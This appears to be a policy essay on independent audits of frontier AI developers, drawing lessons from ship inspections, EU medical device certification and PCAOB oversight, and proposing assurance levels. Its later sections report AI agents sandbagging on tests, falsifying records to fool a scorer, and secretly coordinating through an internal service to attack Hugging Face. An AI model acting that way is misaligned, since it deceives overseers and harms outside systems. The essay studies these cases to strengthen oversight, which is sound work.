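The independence rules in Illinois and California mostly cover obvious conflicts, such as shared financial interests or an auditor seeking a job with the company during the audit. A developer in Illinois can still replace its auditor after a critical report. Gujarat's old audit system was stricter than the Illinois law in some respects, because it certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, but its auditors still filed many false reports.

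It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated standard but would have to add expertise in frontier AI. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but most of their experience is in testing models, and many have research relationships with the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski claim that the law forbids such relationships. That seems too strong, because the law bans shared financial interests, and joint research does not always involve one. They also founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if the state created such a profession.

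In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI assessments at the specialist nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. Many other people with the right skills work for the developers or used to work for them.

Auditors who used to work at a company know where problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends there and own its shares. If an auditor holds $2 million of shares in a former employer, and a damning report would reduce their value by 5%, publishing it would cost the auditor $100,000. Selling the shares first would remove this conflict, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.

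Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and would make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also propose a waiting period for people changing jobs. Where this would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under supervision. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the former employee's work.

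### The remedies with only a few clients

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. An AI regime might have five large developers and about as many competent auditors, which would make some remedies easier and others almost impossible.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A specialist that audited five AI developers for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 20% of its income from each. To reduce each developer's share to 10%, it would need to earn half of its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

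A large consulting firm could easily meet the 10% limit, because even an expensive AI audit would be a tiny part of its revenue. But such a firm may have other business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. A limit on audit income needs to come with restrictions on consulting and marketing deals, or it will favour firms whose conflicts are less visible.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large business customers. They do not yet recommend any of them, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

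A levy would be easy to collect from five rich companies. Illinois already plans to charge developers for administering its law and could charge them for audits in a similar way. But pooling the money would not achieve much if developers still chose their auditors, because auditors can compete on leniency even when the price is fixed, as New York's garages show.

**Assigned auditors.** California's expert panel and Stein and colleagues have both raised the idea of assigning auditors, so that developers do not choose their own. But the pool of AI auditors might be very small. If there were six qualified auditors and each had a disqualifying tie to half of the developers, a typical developer would have only three possible auditors. It would soon be assigned the same ones again, but it still could not dismiss them for a critical report, which is the main benefit of assignment.

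Changing auditors often would also be wasteful, since a new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. The supply-chain audits suggest that familiarity leads auditors to record fewer violations, but a 4% drop may be acceptable in exchange for an auditor who knows where to look. A term of two or three years, which neither side could end early without the regulator's consent, might be a fair balance.

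Developers could fairly object that an auditor assigned to OpenAI this year and Google the next would carry secrets between competitors. Requiring separate teams or a gap between assignments to prevent this would use up scarce staff, as it would with embedded evaluators.

If a regulator rechecked 20% of audits, as in Gujarat, it would recheck only one of five AI audits a year. It would do better to recheck a fifth of the work within every audit. A second team could repeat some tests, interview a few of the same employees and trace one or two release decisions from the original records. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of each model that the auditor tested. The auditor would also need to keep its evidence, but an Illinois developer can prevent it from doing so.

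The team that re-checks an audit also needs to be independent of the original auditor. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks could not compete for audits of the same plants. Government institutes could do the back-checks for AI, since they have their own experts and do not need developers' fees. They may still need developers' cooperation to get access, unless the law guarantees it.

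Paying auditors for accuracy is hard to copy in AI, because no laboratory reading shows whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. A regulator could pay a bonus for repeatable results, such as test scores that a second team confirms, but auditors might then neglect the questions that require judgement. Planting problems for auditors to find would give a broader measure of accuracy, and Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal along these lines.

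Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. In a market this small, it could read every report and compare how different auditors treated the same practice. Its strongest penalty, removing an auditor, would be hard to use. If only three auditors were qualified, removing one would eliminate a third of the country's capacity and might leave a developer without a legally required audit. Auditors would know that the body was reluctant to do this, so it would need smaller penalties that it could use routinely, such as fines, published criticism, or withdrawing an auditor's approval for only one subject, like biosecurity.

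The body would also have to hire people who can tell a good audit from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues want it to pay more than the government does and to draw a significant share of its board from outside both the AI and auditing industries. These measures would help it compete for staff and resist pressure, but at first it would probably recruit from the same few hundred people as the auditors it supervised.

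## Whether standards fall when jurisdictions differ

A body that supervises auditors has authority only within its own jurisdiction. If Illinois began to punish lenient auditors and other states did not, developers might try to be assessed in a more lenient state. Pessimists predict a race to the bottom, in which companies move to the most lenient place or get certified there, and other governments weaken their rules to keep the business. Optimists predict that the strictest large market will set the standard for everyone, because a company that sells everywhere may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than to make several versions. Political scientists call this the California effect, after that state's limits on car exhaust.

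### When each prediction holds

Both things happen, and which one is more likely depends largely on three conditions.

- The cost of moving. Changing a ship's country of registration is mostly paperwork, while moving a steelworks is close to impossible.
- Whether the duty follows the seller or the buyer. A rule for companies based in a state gives them a reason to leave. A rule for everyone who sells there does not, because a company that leaves still has to comply unless it gives up its customers in the state.
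- Whether a certificate from one place is valid in another. This arrangement, mutual recognition, spares companies duplicate checks but also lets them use whichever certifier is easiest.

If a rule costs a company $10 million a year but applies only to companies based in the state, a $30 million move out of the state pays for itself in three years. If the rule applies to everyone who sells in the state, a company that earns $400 million a year from customers there will keep selling there and comply. It might still sell a worse version elsewhere, so it will follow the strict rule everywhere only if keeping separate versions costs more than $10 million a year.

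### Ships and their flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that is supposed to supervise it. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships that foreigners own or control, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the United Nations shipping agency (IMO). A shipowner can therefore change flags easily, and the duty to supervise the ship passes to the country that sells the new registration.

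Owners have used this freedom widely. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) reports that Greek owners have the largest fleet, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest registries. Those three registries hold about 45% of the world's carrying capacity. Only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

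Countries can inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. Standards might have collapsed if flag states had been the only inspectors. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement among European countries and Canada, inspectors can detain a substandard ship and, in the worst cases, ban it from the region's ports. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60% of them, detained 688 ships and banned 19. The organization also puts flags on a white, grey or black list based on how often inspectors detained their ships over three years.

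| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | Black |

The three largest open registries were all on the white list, though Panama would have lost its place with 32 more detentions. Inspectors concentrate on ships they consider risky, so the differences between flags may be smaller than the table shows. Even so, the three registries' records are far closer to Norway's than to Cameroon's.

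One likely reason is that inspectors prioritize ships by risk, and a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list. A registry that let its standards slide would therefore become less attractive to owners who trade with Europe, so registries have something to compete on besides leniency.

Inspections also seem to improve individual ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, examined 874 repeat inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies than the time before. Some of that fall could be luck, because a ship that does unusually badly once will usually do better next time. Owners of the worst ships may also have stopped sending them to Sweden, in which case the repeat inspections would have missed them.

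Ports later replaced their routine inspections with a system that targets risky ships. Between 2008 and 2017, inspections fell from roughly 24,000 a year to 18,000 and detentions from about 1,200 to 700, according to SWZ Maritime, a shipping magazine. Fewer inspections produce fewer detentions, but the share of inspections that ended in detention also fell, from about 5% to 4%, even though better targeting alone should have raised it. That share has since stopped improving and was 4.18% in 2025, which the Paris MoU describes as significantly higher than before the pandemic.

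The system's main weakness is that it only reaches ships that need to use its members' ports. The Paris MoU warns that some substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Others claim a flag they have no right to fly. The IMO listed 580 falsely flagged ships in 2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). About 90% of the tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions, so their operators have little reason to satisfy European port inspectors.

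Some tankers caught flying a false flag switch to another fraudulent registry, and others move to a real one with weak enforcement. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how many ships carrying Russian oil turned to Russia's own flag as other registries closed to them and detentions rose. As a result, ships whose owners want access to strict ports are fairly well run, while ships whose owners can do without that access are much worse.

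### Medical devices and the PIP implants

The European Union regulates medical devices in nearly the opposite way. A manufacturer hires a "notified body", a private certifier that a national government has approved. Crowell & Moring's *New European Commission Medical Device Safety Initiatives Aimed at Notified Bodies* notes that a check made in one member state is valid throughout the EU. This system relies on every country trusting certifiers that other governments supervise, whereas a port can inspect a Liberian ship for itself.

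Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, began selling silicone breast implants in 2001 and chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. More than 300,000 women received PIP implants over the following decade, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants*. EU Monitor reports around 30,000 in France, so about nine in ten of the women lived outside France, in countries with no direct authority over the factory.

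The French regulator, AFSSAPS, reviewed its own role after the health minister asked for a report in December 2011. Its *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* describes an inspection in June 2001 that found a significant number of problems. PIP's answers satisfied the inspectors, and they did not return until March 2010. Between the two inspections, the regulator relied on TÜV Rheinland, which did not send it the annual reports, and on doctors' reports of ruptured implants and other complications.

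Those reports were a poor warning system. Health professionals sent in eight in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, and until 2009 the rupture rate looked similar to other manufacturers'. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. After the regulator suspended sales, doctors and others filed 11 times as many reports in 21 months as in the previous nine years, many of them late reports of ruptures from 2008 and 2009.

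AFSSAPS found no obvious reason to think that even a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. This conclusion is convenient for a regulator that had not inspected the company for almost nine years, and the 2010 inspection did help to expose the fraud. The report's recommendations are more persuasive. They include surprise visits in which inspectors compare a company's raw material purchases with the number of products it makes.

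The French account gives no sign that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, so the scandal is better evidence of the danger of relying on someone else's check than of a race to the bottom. An undercover investigation by the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* in 2012 found something closer to such a race. Reporters invented a hip implant modelled on a recalled product and approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. They stated in its file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal, but still got the design passed as acceptable. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), certifiers competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. A Hungarian certifier said that clients rarely, if ever, failed. The 14 certifiers were not a random sample, but a manufacturer looking for an easy pass would also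 have been selective.

Mutual recognition makes a few lenient certifiers much more harmful. If each of n certifiers independently has a chance p of passing a dangerous product, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each certifier independently has a 5% chance of approving a substandard product, the chance that at least one will approve it is about 98% with 75 certifiers and about 23% with five. A manufacturer who can keep trying needs only one approval to sell everywhere, so the average quality of certifiers offers little protection.

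The consequences for TÜV Rheinland also varied by country. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence of a problem. The court left certifiers' liability to each country's law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 2018, France's highest court overturned a ruling that had favoured TÜV Rheinland (Medical Xpress, *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants*, 2018), and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found the firm negligent. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that another French court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 in 2023. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the regulations and that tracking down the fraud was not its role. Certifiers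 have little reason to be careful if penalties come 13 years after the discovery and only in some countries.

*EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that, under reforms from 2013, a government could approve a certifier only after a joint assessment with experts from the European Commission and other countries. Certifiers had to make random surprise visits to factories and test samples, or risk losing their approval. *EU Regulation Medical Devices Changes Continue* (McGuireWoods, 2013) puts the minimum at one such visit every three years. EUbusiness (2013) adds that where a manufacturer might substitute a cheaper material, as PIP did, the certifier also had to compare quantities of raw materials and finished products. A regulation adopted in 2017 also barred certifiers from advising a manufacturer on the device under assessment.

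Many certifiers left the market or lost their approval. Their number fell from 75 to 58 over several years, and only 11 had approval under the new regulation by February 2020, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024), from the certifiers' trade association, counted 42 by the end of 2023. By then, the certifiers surveyed had received 14,539 applications under the new rules and issued 4,873 certificates. According to *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective*, the shortage and extra paperwork have raised costs steeply, and dentists can expect fewer products to choose from.

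It is much harder to tell whether patients are safer. In 2014, more than 40 certifiers were preparing or making surprise visits, but the Commission admitted it had no reliable information on the number of visits or their effects, according to Pinsent Masons. The reforms did at least address the right problem, because joint assessment gives countries that must accept a certificate some say in who issues it.

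### Foreign auditors and American inspectors

Shared trust breaks down when a government keeps foreign inspectors out. The US board that oversees financial auditors, the PCAOB, is supposed to inspect every auditor of a US-listed company, wherever the auditor works, but some governments have refused to let it in. This let researchers compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors doing the same job whom it could not, a comparison unavailable within the United States.

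Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection did better on three measures. They more often warned that a client might go out of business, they more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Before the inspection programme began, there was no observable difference between these auditors and those not open to inspection, which makes it less likely that the countries open to inspection simply had better auditors all along.

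More warnings are not always better, since an auditor who fears inspectors might issue them to be safe, but that would not explain the lower level of profit manipulation. A more serious problem is that countries refusing inspection may have differed in other ways that began to matter in the same years, such as how their courts treated fraud. Governments decided who got inspected, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat.

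The improvement appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. So a local regulator did not make foreign inspections redundant, which is a reason for caution when one government proposes to rely on another's oversight.

Inspections can also help people outside the inspecting country. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for clients not listed in the United States. The board had no mandate to protect investors in those companies, yet the audits improved after the auditors' first US inspection. An audit firm that has trained its staff and tightened its procedures for one set of clients presumably applies those improvements to the rest.

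### Where AI developers could escape

According to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), the US state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in effect means every major developer in the world. A developer could not avoid these laws by moving its head office from San Francisco to Texas. It would have to cut off users in all three states, which have more than a fifth of the American population, and that would cost far more than an audit.

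There are early signs that the strictest states are setting the standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws. The Mondaq briefing advises developers to build a single programme and plan for the shortest deadline, Illinois's 24 hours for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, OpenAI may have found the Illinois bill easy to support because developers will write their own safety frameworks under it.

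Some duties will spread across jurisdictions more readily than others. Training a frontier model costs too much for any developer to train one for Illinois and another for Texas, so one state's rule about how to train or test a model will probably affect users everywhere. Developers can much more easily vary the filters on a finished product by location. They could also report an incident only to the states that require it.

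A model that a developer uses only internally may be beyond a state's reach, like a ship that never enters its ports. Illinois requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use, but the computers, staff and records may all be in other states or abroad. A company that did its most dangerous work before releasing anything in Illinois could avoid the law until it launched a product there.

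Legislators can also leave this gap open by defining an incident narrowly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover attacks like this one, which its sponsors learned about two days before they introduced it.

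Port inspectors are effective largely because they can keep a ship in harbour until its owner fixes it. The Illinois attorney general can only ask a court for a fairly small penalty. The European Commission comes closest to having a port inspector's power because it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If one regulator becomes competent at inspections, other places could benefit, as investors in 55 countries apparently did from American inspections. Illinois could afford to be that regulator for the United States because it can charge developers for its costs, but its legislature would have to grant better access and stronger powers.

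A foreign government could also refuse access, as some have refused the PCAOB. If a developer trained its models in such a country, an Illinois auditor might have to rely on whatever documents the company brought home. A foreign developer with no American office or assets could ignore a fine, even if many people in Illinois used its models.

**Whose audits count.** Other states may soon have to decide whether to accept each other's audits. Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits compulsory, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The cheapest option for Utah would be to accept the Illinois audit, but Illinois doesn't approve auditors, so Utah would be trusting whoever the developer had picked. The small number of qualified auditors limits a developer's ability to shop for a lenient one, but a single lenient auditor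 would be enough to undermine the audit requirement in every state that accepted its reports. The EU's joint assessments suggest a better arrangement, in which states agree on the auditors before accepting each other's audits.

### A floor or a ceiling

Congress could settle many of these differences with a national rule. If states may still set stricter rules, a developer selling across the country must meet the strictest one in force, federal or state. If they may not, the developer need only meet the federal rule.

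A weak federal ceiling removes protection from people already covered by stricter state rules, while a weak floor does little harm because it leaves those rules in place. The difference is much smaller if the federal rule is strong. Since nobody yet knows what an adequate safety standard looks like, Congress could easily set it too low, and a floor would make that mistake less harmful and easier to correct. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel in December that even a three-year ban on state rules was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

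The California effect also gives rise to the main democratic objection to a floor. If developers build one product for the strictest state, legislators in California or Illinois will in practice make rules for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Supporters sometimes describe state laws as purely local choices, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that these laws will improve developers everywhere.

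Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warns that the cost of differing state rules could lead some services to leave a state. He also points to rules that conflict, such as online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it.

The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also covers state AI laws of all kinds, not just those on frontier safety. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, but only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and those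 are similar enough for a developer to use one compliance programme. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for a small company selling hiring software in 20 states than for OpenAI.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. This would address contradictory rules while preserving state rules that are only stricter. But states could still require several audits of the same conduct, which seems the most likely source of extra cost without extra safety.

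Fiefia defends state laws as "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. But testing them requires comparing the safety records of developers under strict and lenient rules. That comparison becomes harder as more developers adopt the strictest state's rules nationwide, and impossible if all of them do, because none would remain under the lenient rules.

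States could still learn a lot about audits. If California assigned auditors, as its expert panel suggested it consider, while developers in Illinois chose their own, two auditors hired in different ways would examine the same company in the same year. If the assigned auditor kept finding serious problems that the chosen one had missed or played down, legislators would have good evidence about which system to copy. The second audit would then work as a back-check and be worth paying for. But the states would have to give both auditors the same scope and similar access, and officials would need to read both reports without the developer's redactions.

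## What an audit of a frontier AI developer can establish

An auditor sent to a company like OpenAI would have to take some things on trust. The auditor might accept the company's list of its models, for instance, or assume that its test records are genuine. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor takes on trust. The auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements at the lowest level, but at the highest should reach the right answer even if the company is trying to cheat.

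### The four levels

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Available now |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
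| AAL-3: high | Several years | Every model and process, and all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice site inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

These are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that heavy investment begins soon.

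In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests one AI system and reads a little about how the company built and released it. Some professions would not call such a limited check an audit. It can reveal a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between the company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor accepts most of the company's other statements, including those about how it trained the model. The audit therefore can't rule out an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out, a practice that differs from the documents, or a model the company never mentioned. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

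At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares release decisions with the records, and asks staff how they make those decisions in practice. It also confirms that the model it tested is the one customers use. The company hands over its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. An audit at this level can expose carelessness, policies that staff ignore, and selective reporting of favourable results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so a secret training run could escape notice.

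At AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default, and auditors review major decisions as managers make them. They account for the company's computing power, so a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the figures. Someone other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. The audit should uncover most concealment. This still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

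AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where governments check on rivals they do not trust. Brundage and colleagues think it might be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would inspect the company, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. The teams could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the records.

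Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are not yet feasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For now, even in the best available audit, auditors have to assume that the company isn't committing fraud. Such an audit should not reassure anyone who suspects a developer of lying, but it is still worth having because it can catch carelessness, which can be just as dangerous.

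The Illinois law does not set an assurance level. Its auditors will examine compliance across the company, which resembles AAL-2, but they have no explicit right to interview staff or test models. An AAL-2 audit also costs about as much as the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, so the penalty might give a developer little financial reason to get audited.

No frontier developer seems to have completed an audit of its whole organization. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers had instead commissioned tests of particular abilities, such as scheming (tested by Apollo Research) and hacking (tested by the firm Irregular), and held ordinary information-security certificates.

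The outside findings published since then are useful but similarly narrow. Neither SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's biological safeguards nor METR's review of Anthropic's risk report establishes whether the developer involved follows its safety framework.

### Obstacles to a stronger conclusion

An auditor who can test only the finished public product learns little about the developer's other models, such as unfinished versions, special versions for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions. The product's safety also depends on its settings. If the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter, the risk can change even though the model stays the same. A thief who copies the model can run it without the filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

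A secure computing environment can give auditors deeper access with less risk of a leak. It lets the auditor test a model without copying it and prevents the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An Illinois auditor could adopt the same rule for disputes over which materials are "reasonably necessary".

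**There is no agreed standard for "safe enough".** Suppose an auditor finds that a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people will try, how soon the company would notice them, and how much harm the instructions could do. The auditor can measure how often the safeguard works but has no accepted criteria for weighing these other factors.

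Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This would stop an auditor from changing the pass mark to suit a client, but it would not show that the pass mark was set at the right level.

Auditors have to infer how a model will behave in ordinary use from how it behaves during tests. The inference fails if the model recognizes a test and acts differently, for example by deliberately performing badly on a dangerous task. Auditors with access to the model's inner workings are more likely to notice this, which is another reason why testing only the finished product is inadequate.

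METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It found that OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks using software tools) wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work, and looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained falsified entries, though all the successful falsifications it found were small-scale and obvious. An auditor who relies on such records needs an independent source to compare them with.

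**Internal use.** Some of the riskiest work happens before release, when a company may switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assurance largely missed this period. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

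### The wait for the next audit

If a developer has one audit a year and a fault arises at a random moment, the next audit will be six months away on average. That is also the average time to detection if the auditor never misses the fault. If audits are T months apart and each has an independent chance p of catching the fault, the average wait is

T × (1/p − 1/2).

With yearly audits that each catch the fault half the time, the average wait is 18 months.

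The industry changes a lot in six months. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines models' results on many tests. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands about every seven weeks, or nearly four times every six months. The auditor of a single developer would see fewer changes, because no company produces a new leader every seven weeks. But the company could still easily move on to its next model before the auditor finished examining the current one.

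Auditing every three months would cut the average wait before a fault is found to about six weeks, assuming the auditor always caught it. However, an AAL-2 audit takes months, so the company would be under almost constant audit. The few hundred specialists in the field could not do this for every developer.

Gomez and colleagues think that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, partly because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about governance last longest. A yearly check might therefore be enough to establish who has the authority to stop a release, but not whether the filters still work.

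### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose a timetable based on these differences. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident could trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the product for changes in behaviour and settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new check. Similarly, in aviation, an organization that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

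An auditor might certify a model on the condition that its biological filter stays on for every user. If the company turned off the filter for one group of customers, the certificate would lapse or the auditor would downgrade it. This would give readers some protection against relying on an outdated conclusion.

It is difficult to decide which changes matter. Suppose a certificate depends on five conditions, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing in a given month. The chance that all five still hold is 59% after one month and 21% after three. If any change cancelled the whole certificate, it would be cancelled most of the time, and customers would learn to ignore the warnings. It would be better to attach conditions to individual findings, so that a change to the biological filter did not cancel a finding about protection against theft.

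Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. The company will usually know about a change before the auditor does, and it has an incentive to understate its size. Automated monitoring would reduce this problem, but only for changes that software can detect.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Küsters warns that a monitor able to spot misconduct in one agent's record may not raise useful alarms across millions of records. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and misbehave seriously in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will raise 90 genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If about 11 in 12 alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously. An auditor should therefore check how staff responded to past alarms as well as whether the monitor was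 running.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of these ideas because OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21 and announced a third-party assessment on July 29. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free computing, which is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

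The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and some began looking for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, as a message board. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

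The investigators had extensive access to evidence of what the agents did. With the help of AI, they read more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this sample, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. To check how complete this set was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method whenever they have two sources that ought to match.

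METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, and it had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made mistakes that took them some time to notice. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

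The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the agents got into other systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the planned repairs would work. An outsider would need answers to the excluded questions to know whether OpenAI is safer now. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should cover root causes and remedies, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

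OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR was honest to disclose this, and its worry is another argument for a legal right of access.

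A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, commented that the terms were far too restrictive. The reader called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies would not grant it voluntarily, the reader wanted lawmakers to consider making it compulsory after serious incidents.

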